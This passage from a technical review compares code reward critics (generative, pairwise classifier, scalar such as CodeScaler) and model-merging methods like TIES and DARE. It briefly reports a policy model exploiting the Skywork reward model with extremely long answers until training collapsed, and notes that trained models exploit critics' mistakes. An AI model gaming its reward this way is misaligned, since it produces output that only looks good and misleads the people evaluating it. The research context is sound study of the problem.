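The extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the 3B critic made as many judgements as in the win-count method, but the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities instead of counting wins, the trained model scored only 30.1%.

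But the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of generation, because the generative critics were trained on human-written feedback and the scalar models weren't. The results also don't include a scalar model whose scores were converted into win counts, so part of the gain may come from using ranks as rewards, regardless of the critic. On MATH-500, a set of math problems with checkable answers, the differences at 3B were smaller. The trained model solved 42.6% with the scalar reward, 44.8% with the probability and 45.6% with win counts.

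### When the better judge is the worse reward

A generative critic can also train a model without producing numerical scores. In online DPO, the model being trained writes two new answers to each prompt, and the critic picks the one for the DPO update to favour. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used this method to compare A/B classifiers with reasoning critics.

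The task was creative writing, where no test can determine which story is better. The researchers trained a 32B evaluator on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using votes as the labels. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label other pairs for training critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and later to evaluate the stories that the trained models wrote.

The reasoning critics agreed with the evaluator more often than the A/B classifiers did at every size, but they were usually worse as rewards. When a 4B critic provided the reward for training a 4B model, the best version reached an Elo rating of 961 with the A/B classifier and 803 with the reasoning critic. On the usual Elo scale, a 158-point lead means winning about 71% of head-to-head comparisons.

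The A/B classifier also gave the higher peak in seven of eight combinations of critic size and model size. The exception was the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), which peaked at 1,048 with the reasoning critic and 1,013 with the classifier. The uncertainty range for the gap between the two peaks excluded zero in five of the eight combinations.

Training was also less stable with reasoning critics. Over the eight combinations, models trained with them lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for models trained with classifiers. The 4B model in the first comparison fell from 803 to 501, which put it below a model trained with an ordinary 4B reasoning model that had never learned to judge stories.

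More accurate versions of the same critic weren't always better rewards either. One reasoning critic agreed with the evaluator on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but using the earlier version as the reward produced the better writer.

The mismatch between verdicts and numbers can't explain these results, because online DPO uses only verdicts. Raychev and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning rewarded the critics for correct verdicts without checking their arguments, so the arguments might work on the training stories but fail on the new kinds of stories that a model writes as it changes.

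The ranking itself may also be unreliable. The A/B classifiers learned directly from the correct letter, while the reasoning critics learned through reinforcement learning, so the two differ in training method as well as in reasoning. The evaluator is also an A/B classifier, and it may share weaknesses with the smaller classifiers that learned from it.

A different large model compared stories from the two kinds of training and picked those from training with the A/B classifiers in 42 of 80 cases, which is nearly even. A high rating also didn't guarantee varied writing. In the 4B combination, 94% of the stories from the A/B-trained model at its peak began with the same line.

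It is hard to know how much of this applies to code. A code critic can learn from test results, which are harder to dispute than votes on stories. But a model in training will write programs unlike those the critic learned from, so the critic's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs may be just as misleading for code.

### A scalar reward for code

Zhu and colleagues used scalar models as the reward for training code models, and they designed CodeScaler to judge the kinds of programs that appear during such training. They first trained an 8B model on 24,000 competition problems with real tests as the reward, and kept the programs it wrote, from early failures to good later solutions. They then trained CodeScaler to score the programs that passed every test above those that failed any.

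The researchers also added pairs in which the worse program solved a different problem. These pairs teach the critic to check whether a program follows the instruction, not just whether it looks well written.

They then trained new models on the same problems with different rewards. The figures below are the percentages of programs that passed all tests, averaged over four code benchmarks.

| Reward | 8B model | 14B model |
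|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Real tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 38.6 | 43.4 |

Zhu and colleagues say CodeScaler can do better than the tests it learned from because its scores are finer. When all of a model's programs for a problem fail, the tests give them all the same reward and the model learns nothing, but a scalar critic can still rank them.

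CodeScaler also outperformed tests by 0.6 to 2.2 points on two collections of synthetic problems it wasn't trained on. The tests were a weaker baseline there because they were machine-written and less thorough.

Part of the result comes from safeguards around the critic. Tests automatically reject a program that isn't valid code, but a reward model may give it a high score. The researchers therefore accept only answers with a single block of code that passes a syntax check, and everything else gets a reward of zero. For valid programs, they convert the critic's score z into

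reward = ln(1 + e^z),

which is always above zero. A score of −2 becomes 0.13 and a score of 4 becomes 4.02, so even a poor program earns more than an invalid one.

Adding these safeguards to Skywork-V2-8B raised the 8B model's average from 29.3% to about 32.0%. Replacing Skywork with CodeScaler and keeping the safeguards raised it to 38.6%, so most of the improvement came from changing the critic.

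This difference is surprising because Skywork and CodeScaler scored almost the same for correctness on the pairs of Paul and colleagues, at 87.3% and 87.4%. They were further apart on the study's harder tests. On pairs with misleading notes and similar tricks, Skywork scored about 57% and CodeScaler 72% to 75%. CodeScaler also ranked the lists of 40 programs better, with correlations of about 0.44, against 0.38 for Skywork.

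Best-of-N results were also a poor predictor of how well a model worked as a training reward. A 4B version of CodeScaler did worse than Skywork when choosing among eight programs (39.8% against 41.2%). But it did far better than Skywork as a reward for training the 8B model, reaching 37.2%, about as good as real tests. Even the 1.7B version reached 35.4%.

Skywork may have failed partly because the model in training learned to exploit it. In a longer run on 44,000 problems with Skywork as the reward, answers became extremely long, the reward collapsed and training broke down. With CodeScaler, training stayed stable and the model reached 39.6%. Zhu and colleagues didn't test an A/B classifier or a generative critic as the reward, so their results show that a scalar model can work well in code training, but not whether it works better than the other two.

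### Why the results differ

The table puts these comparisons beside CodeFavor's. "Pairwise" and "pointwise" describe how the critic judged.

| Study | Designs compared | Same training pairs? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | pairwise A/B and pairwise generative | yes | generative judged slightly better |
| Wang, Gan and colleagues | pointwise scalar and pairwise A/B | yes | A/B judged unfamiliar data better |
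| Paul and colleagues | pointwise scalar and pointwise generative | no | scalar judged far better |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | pointwise scalar and pairwise generative | yes, but only the generative critic saw written feedback | generative ranked better; as a reward, it needed win counts to show a clear lead |
| Raychev and colleagues | pairwise A/B and pairwise generative | yes, but with different training methods | generative judged better but was usually the worse reward |
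| Zhu and colleagues | pointwise scalar and real tests | does not apply | scalar was a slightly better reward |

A generative critic seems to benefit more than a scalar one from seeing both programs together. When scoring programs separately, a scalar critic can still express a small difference between them, while a generative critic loses it by rounding. This is why generative critics can do well in pairwise comparisons but badly on the *Themis* benchmark.

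Training data can matter more than the choice of form. Themis-RM-8B and Skywork-V2-8B are both scalar models based on Qwen3-8B, yet they score 9.8 points apart on the code pairs. This gap is larger than the 6-point gap between the two forms in *GRAM*, where the training data were matched. The 36.7-point gap between Skywork-V2-8B and R3-8B therefore can't be attributed entirely to generation.

CodeScaler and Skywork show that two critics of the same form can do equally well on a fixed benchmark but very differently as training rewards. On the benchmark, a critic picks the better of two existing programs. During training, it has to rank a whole group of programs while the model being trained keeps changing in ways that increase its reward, including by exploiting the critic's mistakes.

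## How can averaging two models' weights keep both skills?

Averaging can keep much of both skills if the two models started from the same base model and their training changes don't conflict. The average contains half of each model's changes, and half of a change often gives more than half the benefit. But if the two skills require opposite changes to the same weight, averaging cancels them.

### Averaging and adding

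Two specialists fine-tuned from the same base model have the same number of weights in the same positions, so a developer can combine them weight by weight. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, give the formula for merging two critics of general text:

θ_merged = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B.

θ_A and θ_B are the specialists' weights, and α sets the share that comes from A. With α = 0.5, a weight of 0.30 in A and 0.34 in B becomes 0.32. CodeFavor's merged critics are simple averages of this kind. Averaging needs no data or further training.

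Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, work with the changes instead of the weights themselves. A specialist's task vector is its weights minus those of the base model:

τ_A = θ_A − θ_0.

The merged model is then

θ_merged = θ_0 + λ(τ_A + τ_B).

This equals the simple average when λ = 0.5 and adds both sets of changes in full when λ = 1. Ilharco and colleagues choose λ by testing several values on held-out examples.

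They also showed that a task vector can carry a specific behaviour. They trained a language model on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, both 0 at the start. Skill A needs the first weight at 1, and skill B needs the second weight at 1. The losses are

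L_A = (1 − w₁)² and L_B = (1 − w₂)².

Both losses start at 1. Fine-tuning for A moves the weights to (1, 0), and fine-tuning for B moves them to (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), where each loss is 0.25, so the merged model keeps three quarters of each gain. Adding the task vectors instead gives (1, 1), where the merged model keeps both gains in full.

The outcome changes if the two skills depend on the same weight:

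| What the skills need | Average keeps | Sum keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A needs the first weight at 1, B the second | 75% of each gain | 100% of each gain |
| Both need the same weight at 1 | 100% | 0% |
| A needs a weight at +1, B needs it at −1 | 0% | 0% |

When both skills require the same change to a weight, adding the two changes applies it twice. The weight ends up at 2, as far from 1 as it was at the start. When the skills require opposite changes, the two add up to zero, so no value of λ helps.

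The cosine similarity of two task vectors separates these cases. It is 0 when the changes are unrelated, 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they are opposite. Ilharco and colleagues found values mostly close to 0 for image classifiers trained on different tasks. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) reports 0.06 to 0.10 for two specialists trained on easier and harder tasks from one benchmark.

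Adding can still fail when the cosine is 0. Suppose skill A also requires the second weight to stay at 0, so that its loss is (1 − w₁)² + w₂². The task vectors are the same as before, but the sum now keeps none of A's gain and the average keeps half. The result depends on whether B's changes affect the computations that A relies on, and the angle between the vectors doesn't measure that.

### Half the change for three quarters of the gain

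The average does well in the first case because the loss is curved. The first half of the move from 0 to 1 removes three quarters of the loss, and the second half removes the rest. With k specialists that need different weights, each gets 1/k of its change and keeps

1 − (1 − 1/k)²

of its gain. That is 75% for two specialists, 56% for three and 44% for four.

Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, measured something similar in a real model with 421 million weights. The model answers multiple-choice questions in one step, much like a classification critic. Averages of two, three and four specialists kept 75%, 61% and 52% of the gains. The close match is partly luck, because they measured accuracy rather than squared error.

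Accuracy can also change abruptly. Suppose a classification critic's margin for the right program is −0.2 in the base model and 1.0 in the specialist. If the margin moves in proportion to the weights, it is 0.4 at the halfway point, so the verdict is right. If the margin instead goes from −1.0 to 0.6, it is −0.2 halfway, and the verdict is still wrong. How much of a skill the averaged model keeps therefore depends on how far the specialist moved past the point where its verdicts changed.

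This may explain why Khan and colleagues saw large differences between skills. Moving halfway to a single specialist kept 75% to 83% of the gain for three skills, but only 33% for ignoring misleading instructions planted in the text. The 33% figure is very uncertain because the test for that skill had only 106 items.

### Why both models need the same starting point

Two networks can compute the same thing with their neurons in a different order. Suppose a small network has two neurons. One computes max(0, x₁), the other computes max(0, x₂), and the output is the first result minus the second. A second network has the same neurons in swapped positions, with their output weights swapped too, so it gives the same output for every input. If we average the two networks' weights, each neuron responds equally to both inputs, and its output weight is zero because +1 and −1 cancel. The averaged network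 therefore returns zero for every input.

*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes this freedom to reorder neurons as a main obstacle to merging separately trained networks. Fine-tuned copies of one base model largely avoid this problem because pretraining has fixed what each neuron does.

Researchers test whether two models are compatible by measuring the loss L along the straight line between them. The loss barrier is

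max over t of L((1 − t) θ_A + t θ_B) − ½ (L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)),

where t runs from 0 to 1 and the two models have about the same loss. If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly connected. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) accepts a rise in error of less than 2 percentage points as close enough.

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) ran this test on image models. It found no barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, but it did find one between two models trained from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights. On photographs, the models trained from random weights also ended up about four times as far apart as the fine-tuned ones.

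A shared starting point therefore helps only if the model has already learned enough. According to Crisostomi, training settles into one connected region fairly early, but chance differences such as the order of the examples can send two runs to different regions before that happens. A pretrained language model is long past this stage.

Both models in each of these pairs learned the same task. *Rewarded soups* (2023) found that models also stay connected when reinforcement learning trains them on different rewards. But *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that copies of one language model can end up in a few separate regions when fine-tuned on text classification. *Model soups* (2022) points out that a high learning rate can also push a model out of the shared region. Its precaution is to add models to the average one at a time and keep each only if accuracy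 on held-out data doesn't fall.

Averaging may lose some of each skill even without a barrier. In the two-weight example, A's loss rises smoothly from 0 to 1 along the line from specialist A to specialist B. A shared region keeps the average from failing altogether, but the average lies halfway between the two specialists.

### TIES: dropping small changes and settling conflicts

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identify two ways in which a plain average loses useful changes. A large, important change in one specialist shrinks when the others barely changed that weight. And changes with opposite signs cancel. TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", deals with both in three steps:

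1. Trim: in each task vector, keep only the largest changes and set the rest to zero. The default is to keep the top 20%.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining changes across all specialists and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge: for each weight, average only the remaining changes that have the elected sign.

The result is a single task vector, which the user multiplies by λ (1 by default) and adds to the base model. In this invented example with four weights, trimming keeps the top half of each task vector:

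| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's changes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| B's changes | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| A after trimming | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B after trimming | 0 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0 |
| TIES | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

TIES keeps the important changes to weights 1 and 2 at full size, whereas plain averaging roughly halves them. It also avoids the plain sum's overshoot, because it averages changes that have the same sign instead of adding them.

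The specialists change weight 3 in opposite directions, and the merge keeps A's change because it is larger. This may be better than cancelling both changes, but it doesn't reconcile the two skills. If B's skill depended on having that weight at −0.6, the merged weight is worse for that skill than the base model's weight.

Trimming assumes that most changes are dispensable. Yadav and colleagues found that keeping only the top 20% of each task vector left average performance across eleven specialists about the same. Khan and colleagues found a lot of noise when they compared one of their specialists with an ordinary fine-tuned model and repeated the comparison with other training runs. They estimated that only about 3% of the difference, measured by squared length, came from the specialist's extra data. But if most of a task vector is noise, some of its largest changes may be too, and trimming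 by size would keep them.

Sign disagreements may also be noise. When two task vectors are nearly unrelated, as in McClendon's experiment, their signs differ by chance on about half of the weights that both specialists changed. TIES then makes what McClendon calls an "arbitrary magnitude-based selection" between the two signs.

### DARE: dropping changes at random

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, also try to reduce interference by thinning out the task vectors, but they choose which changes to drop at random. Their method, DARE, has two steps:

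1. Drop: set each change to zero with probability p, often 0.9.
2. Rescale: multiply the remaining changes by 1 / (1 − p), which is 10 when p = 0.9.

The user then merges the thinned task vectors by averaging, adding or TIES. Rescaling keeps the expected size of each change the same, since a change δ survives with probability 1 − p and then becomes δ / (1 − p):

(1 − p) × δ / (1 − p) + p × 0 = δ.

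This works when many small changes act together. Suppose 1,000 weights each change by 0.001, which together adds 1 to a neuron's output. After DARE with p = 0.9, about 100 of those changes remain, each scaled up to 0.01, so the total is still about 1. The total typically shifts by around 0.1 depending on which changes are randomly kept.

DARE would work badly in the two-weight example. Nine times out of ten it would drop A's single important change, and otherwise it would scale that change up to 10, where the loss is 81.

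Language models are closer to the example with 1,000 weights. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually changes a weight by less than 0.002, and that they could drop 90% or more of the changes with little effect. They could drop a larger share in larger models. The method failed after continued pretraining on large amounts of new text, when changes reached about 0.03.

With p = 0.9, a weight that both specialists changed keeps both changes only 1% of the time, so direct collisions are rare. But the remaining changes are ten times as large, and the expected value of every merged weight is the same as without DARE. If the plain sum overshoots, the thinned sum should too. Consistent with this, Khan and colleagues found that adding four full task vectors lowered their model's general accuracy by 9.0 points, and that applying DARE first did not reduce the loss.

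### Averaging outputs instead of weights

A user can also run both specialists and average their answers, which is called an ensemble. If f(x, θ) is the output of a critic with weights θ for the input x, the two methods compute

merged model: f(x, ½θ_A + ½θ_B)

ensemble: ½f(x, θ_A) + ½f(x, θ_B).

Averaging two models' weights would give the same result as averaging their outputs, as an ensemble does, if the output were a linear function of the weights. In a neural network, the two results generally differ. The models in an ensemble don't need a shared starting point and may even have different designs.

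In an ensemble that averages its critics' outputs, the other critics can override a specialist on its own subject. Suppose the security specialist gives the safer program a probability of 0.7 and the efficiency specialist gives it 0.2. The average is 0.45, so the ensemble picks the less safe program. Averaging the outputs of scalar reward models also gives more influence to a critic whose scores vary more. Generative critics need a vote instead, and with two critics every disagreement is a tie.

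The table compares the cost of using two 12-billion-parameter critics in different ways, assuming two bytes per weight and counting only the weights.

| Method | Memory | Model runs per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Merged model | 24 GB | 1 |
| Jointly trained model | 24 GB | 1 |
| Specialist chosen by criterion | 48 GB | 1 |
| Ensemble of both specialists | 48 GB | 2 |

For scalar reward models, *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes an ensemble whose members share one language model and differ only in their output layers. This takes little more memory than a single critic, but the members can't differ as much as full specialists do.

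Merging takes little computation, but the specialists must be trained first. Khan and colleagues built each merged model in seconds on an ordinary processor, though testing it took about a minute on a graphics card. In CodeFavor, the two specialists together are trained on the same pairs as the jointly trained model, so merging saves no training. It does save training when the specialists already exist, or when a developer wants to add a new one without retraining on everything.

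### Three tests of success

"The merged model beat its specialists" can mean several things. Suppose four critics get these invented scores:

| Critic | Correctness | Efficiency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness specialist | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Efficiency specialist | 60 | 78 | 69 |
| Merged | 75 | 73 | 74 |
| Jointly trained | 78 | 76 | 77 |

The merged critic scores 74 on average, and the best specialist scores 70. This is a fairly easy test, because each specialist is weak outside its own subject, so the merged critic can have a higher average without matching either specialist in that specialist's own subject. It is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise use a single specialist for everything.

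To keep both skills, the merged critic would have to match the best specialist on each, but here it scores 5 points lower on both. A user who knows the criterion in advance could do better by choosing the matching specialist.

An average over many skills can hide much larger losses on some of them. *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) merged 20 image classifiers with eleven methods. The merged models averaged 82.7% accuracy, against 93.7% for the specialists. But on the 20% of tasks that merging damaged most, they kept only 68.2% of the specialists' accuracy.

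The share of a skill that a merged model keeps also depends on the measure. Li and colleagues divide the merged model's accuracy by the specialist's. Khan and colleagues measure the share of the gain:

(merged − starting model) / (specialist − starting model).

If the starting model scores 60%, the specialist 75% and the merged model 70%, the merged model keeps 93% of the specialist's accuracy but only 67% of its gain over the starting model. The difference matters for pairwise critics because random guessing scores about 50%, which is already two-thirds of this specialist's accuracy.

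The remaining test compares the merged model with a jointly trained one, which is also a single model and takes the same compute to run. The merged critic in the example fails this test too, scoring 3 points lower. For a fair test, the jointly trained model should start from the same base model and learn from all the specialists' data.

Crisostomi shows that if fine-tuning takes a single step using all the data, adding the task vectors gives exactly the same model as one step of joint training on the summed losses. With more steps, joint training has an advantage because it measures the combined effect of the changes and corrects it. For example, if both skills need the same weight at 1, the first joint step may overshoot to 2, but later steps can bring it back. When specialists are trained separately, the overshoot doesn't occur during training, so training can't correct it.

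Many studies of merging can't compare the merged model with a jointly trained one because the specialists come from different groups and the training data aren't available. McClendon made this comparison and found no significant difference between the merged and jointly trained agents. But with only 168 test tasks and success rates of 12% to 16%, the study could easily have missed a difference of several points.

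## Has a merged critic matched the specialists it was made from?

In two of three studies, the merged critic came close to the specialists or did better. CodeFavor's merged critics usually had a higher average than either specialist, but they often scored slightly below the better one on individual objectives. Kim and colleagues merged two critics of general text, and the result matched or beat each specialist in that specialist's own format. But when Paul and colleagues merged five code critics, each trained on one criterion, the merged critic scored 7 to 13 points below the specialist on every criterion.

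### Two sources of code pairs

Liu and colleagues had eight pairs of commit and revision specialists to average, one for each combination of two output forms and four base models. Both datasets cover many criteria, so neither kind of specialist is specific to correctness, efficiency or security.

The table gives each critic's average accuracy over the three objectives.

| Critic | Commits | Revisions | Merged | Joint training |
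|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, classification | 76.6 | 75.3 | 76.9 | 75.6 |
| Mistral Nemo, generation | 73.1 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 77.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, classification | 68.8 | 72.2 | 74.8 | 72.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, generation | 75.3 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, classification | 73.0 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, generation | 72.1 | 75.5 | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Mistral-7B, classification | 69.3 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 73.5 |
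| Mistral-7B, generation | 69.9 | 72.9 | 74.9 | 76.0 |

The merged critic beat the better specialist in seven of the eight cases. Its average lead across all eight was 1.4 points. The exception was Mistral-7B's merged classification critic, which scored 0.2 points lower than the better specialist.

A higher average is the easiest of the three tests described in the previous section. The next table uses a harder one, comparing the merged critic with the better specialist on each objective. A positive number means the merged critic did better than both specialists.

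| Critic | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, classification | −1.8 | −3.2 | +0.5 |
| Mistral Nemo, generation | +2.0 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, classification | +1.3 | +0.6 | +5.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, generation | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, classification | −0.3 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, generation | −0.1 | +0.6 | +4.4 |
| Mistral-7B, classification | −1.7 | −4.5 | +1.0 |
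| Mistral-7B, generation | −0.6 | +4.0 | +1.9 |
| Average | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.8 |

The merged critics beat the specialists in 13 of the 24 cells, tie in one and lose in ten. Six of the ten losses are on correctness, but they are small. The largest loss is 4.5 points on efficiency, or 16 of the 352 pairs.

Most of these gaps could be due to chance. Under the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, a gap falls outside the 95% range only if it exceeds about 3.8 points on correctness, 4.5 to 5 on efficiency, or 2.3 to 4.2 on security (depending on the critic). Only two of the 24 gaps are clearly large enough, and both are gains on security, by Gemma's classification critic and Llama's generative critic. For the three-objective average, the threshold is roughly 2.3 points, and only Gemma's classification critic exceeds it.

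The comparison also slightly favors the specialists, because the better one is chosen by its test score. If two specialists are equally good, the higher of their scores overstates their skill by about 0.4 standard errors, or nearly a point on efficiency. The merged critics may therefore not be behind on efficiency.

The generative critics trained on commits did no better than guessing on correctness, but averaging them equally with the critics trained on revisions did almost no harm. The merged critics scored 57.0% to 58.8% on correctness, about the same as the critics trained on revisions alone (56.8% to 58.3%). This fits the earlier two-weight example, in which specialist B did not change skill A's weight.

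The efficiency results are less reassuring, because both merged critics scored below the commit specialists. Training on commits raised the efficiency score of Mistral Nemo's classification critic from 69.7% to 79.3%, the largest such gain for any of Nemo's or Mistral-7B's commit specialists. The merged critic scored 76.1%, keeping about two-thirds of that gain. Mistral-7B's commit specialist improved less, from the base model's 66.6% to 69.3%, and merging erased the gain. The merged critic scored 64.8%, the same as the revision specialist.

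The merged critics scored higher than the best specialist in two comparisons on the 145 human-preference pairs, tied in three and scored lower in three, but 145 pairs are too few to add much evidence.

### Merging against joint training in CodeFavor

The merged critic also had a higher average than the jointly trained one in six of eight cases. For classification critics, merging scored higher in all four cases, by 2.1 points on average. For generative critics, each method scored higher in two cases, and merging led by only 0.3 points on average. None of these last four gaps exceeds sampling error, so the two methods are practically tied on generative critics.

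Among classification critics, the merged models' clear lead over the jointly trained ones reflects the poor results of joint training as much as the benefits of merging. None of the four jointly trained classifiers had a higher average than the better of its two specialists, and two were worse at efficiency than both. Mistral Nemo's jointly trained classifier scored 68.8% on efficiency, compared with 79.3% for the commit specialist and 70.5% for the revision specialist. Llama's scored 66.2%, compared with 71.0% and 71.3%.

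It isn't clear why joint training did so badly here. One possible reason is that revision pairs make up two-thirds of the jointly trained critic's examples and commit pairs only one-third, whereas the merged critic takes half of its changes from each specialist. That imbalance would hurt a skill that comes mainly from commits, such as Mistral Nemo's efficiency, but it can't explain a score below both specialists. Sampling equally from the two datasets would be an easy way to test its effect. The training settings may also have suited the classification critics poorly, as the earlier comparison of the two forms suggested.

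The averages also hide a trade-off between efficiency and correctness. Merged critics did better than jointly trained ones on efficiency in seven of eight cases, by 2.4 points on average. On correctness, each method won four cases, but joint training had the two largest leads, with 63.0% against 58.0% for Mistral Nemo's classification critic and 61.7% against 57.1% for Mistral-7B's generative critic. Both leads are larger than sampling error.

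Averaging two models can help even when both learned the same thing, because some of their random errors cancel. Liu and colleagues did not compare their merged critic with an average of two critics trained on the same data with different random seeds, so part of the 1.4-point gain could come from this cancellation rather than from combining two sources.

### A scoring critic and a pairwise critic

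Kim and colleagues did run that control. Their critics judge general text and are generative, so they write feedback before the verdict. One specialist scores a single answer from 1 to 5, and the other picks the better of two answers.

The two specialists learned from the same instructions, answers and 1,000 evaluation criteria, but their judging formats and feedback differed. The scoring specialist trained on 20,000 instructions with five answers each, one for every score. To train the pairwise specialist, the researchers paired each instruction's five answers in all ten possible ways and had GPT-4 write new feedback comparing the two answers in each pair.

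The scoring column below gives the correlation with GPT-4's scores, averaged over three benchmarks. The pairs column gives the percentage agreement with human choices, also averaged over three benchmarks. The merged critics were made with DARE followed by averaging.

| Training | 7B, scoring | 7B, pairs | 8x7B, scoring | 8x7B, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1 | 0.541 | 74.6 |
| Scoring specialist | 0.539 | 64.8 | 0.625 | 64.4 |
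| Pairwise specialist | – | 72.6 | – | 75.4 |
| Joint training | 0.485 | 73.1 | 0.595 | 75.3 |
| Merged | 0.624 | 73.5 | 0.670 | 79.2 |

(The 0.624 seems to include a copying error. One of the three correlations behind it, 0.659, is the larger model's, and the main results give 0.617 for the 7B critic. With that value the average is 0.610, which doesn't change the ranking.)

Both merged critics beat each specialist in that specialist's own format, and they also beat the jointly trained critics. At both sizes, the jointly trained critics were worse at scoring than the scoring specialist.

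The evidence is much stronger for scoring than for pairs at 7B. On one benchmark with 320 judgements, the merged critic had a correlation of 0.666, compared with 0.537 for the specialist, and each figure has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04. The merged critic also did clearly better on the largest benchmark. On the third, it did slightly worse, with 0.548 compared with the specialist's 0.561.

In pairwise comparisons, the 7B critic beat the specialist by an average of 0.9 points across three benchmarks. It scored 3.7 and 3.0 points higher on two of them, but on HHH-Alignment it scored 74.7% to the specialist's 78.7%. HHH-Alignment has only 221 pairs, which alone gives the average a standard error of about one point. So the 7B critic kept its pairwise skill but did not clearly improve it. The larger critic scored at least as high as the matching specialist on all six benchmarks.

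The scoring results call for caution because GPT-4 gave the scores that the critics had to match, and the same version of GPT-4 wrote the feedback that the pairwise specialist learned from. Adding that specialist to the merge may have made the critic more like GPT-4 without necessarily making it a better judge. But this can't be the whole explanation, because joint training used the same feedback and got no such benefit.

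### Merging two critics of the same format

To test whether averaging alone was responsible, Kim and colleagues trained a second copy of each 7B specialist with a different random seed and merged it with the first.

| Critics merged | Scoring | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring specialist alone | 0.539 | 64.8 |
| Two scoring specialists | 0.517 | 64.1 |
| Pairwise specialist alone | – | 72.6 |
| Two pairwise specialists | – | 72.2 |
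| One of each | 0.624 | 73.5 |

Merging two copies did not help and seems to have done slight harm. This makes it less likely that CodeFavor's gains came from cancelling random errors, at least for its generative critics.

However, the control doesn't isolate the effect of the judging format. Both copies of the scoring specialist learned from the same 100,000 examples, while the mixed merge also draws on 200,000 comparisons with new feedback. The benefit might come from that extra information, with merging only avoiding the harm that joint training did. Merging two scoring specialists trained on different instructions would help separate these explanations, but Kim and colleagues didn't try it.

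They interpret this to mean that the two formats are similar enough for one set of weights to handle both, but different enough that each adds something. This is plausible, but it would fit almost any result unless someone measured the similarity beforehand. The cosine similarity of the specialists' task vectors would be a first measure, but none of the three studies reports it.

The researchers also varied each specialist's share in a plain average. Scoring was best with equal shares. Pairwise judging was best with 30% of the scoring specialist and 70% of the pairwise one, so including some of the scoring specialist helped pairwise judging too.

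The choice of merging method mattered mainly for scoring. These figures cover four benchmarks per format, one more than before:

| Method | Scoring | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.652 | 78.1 |
| SLERP | 0.649 | 77.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.582 | 78.9 |
| TIES | 0.614 | 78.6 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.655 | 78.6 |
| DARE with averaging | 0.660 | 78.4 |

SLERP interpolates between the directions of the two weight vectors. Kim and colleagues chose the last method because it did best on these benchmarks, which makes its results a little optimistic. But a plain average comes within 0.008 and 0.4 points of it, so the main finding doesn't depend on that choice.

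The critic merged by task arithmetic often confused the two formats, a problem specific to generative critics. For instance, it wrote a number when it had to choose between two answers. The formula that Kim and colleagues give for task arithmetic is algebraically the same as a plain average, so the worse result must come from a difference in settings. The software may have added larger shares of the two task vectors than the formula implies.

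### Five critics with one criterion each

The *Themis* experiment is a harder test because each specialist was trained to judge code by a different criterion. Paul and colleagues trained five 8B scalar models, each on the pairs for one criterion, and merged them with TIES. They compared the merged model with two jointly trained models. One had no criterion in its prompts, and the other was their normal model, Themis-RM-8B.

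| Criterion | Its own specialist | Merged | Loss | Joint, no criterion | Joint, with criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 90.3 | 83.6 | 6.7 | 90.6 | 91.8 |
| Speed | 82.7 | 70.0 | 12.6 | 80.8 | 83.7 |
| Memory | 83.7 | 73.2 | 10.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| Readability | 71.1 | 62.4 | 8.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Security | 87.3 | 78.4 | 8.9 | 91.9 | 93.3 |
| All pairs | 85.4 | 77.1 | 8.3 | 87.9 | 89.8 |

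(The losses are worked out before rounding. The 85.4% is what a user would get by choosing the matching specialist for every pair, calculated from the number of pairs per criterion.)

Sampling error can't explain these losses. Even for memory, which has the fewest pairs (289), a gap of about 5 points would fall outside the 95% range.

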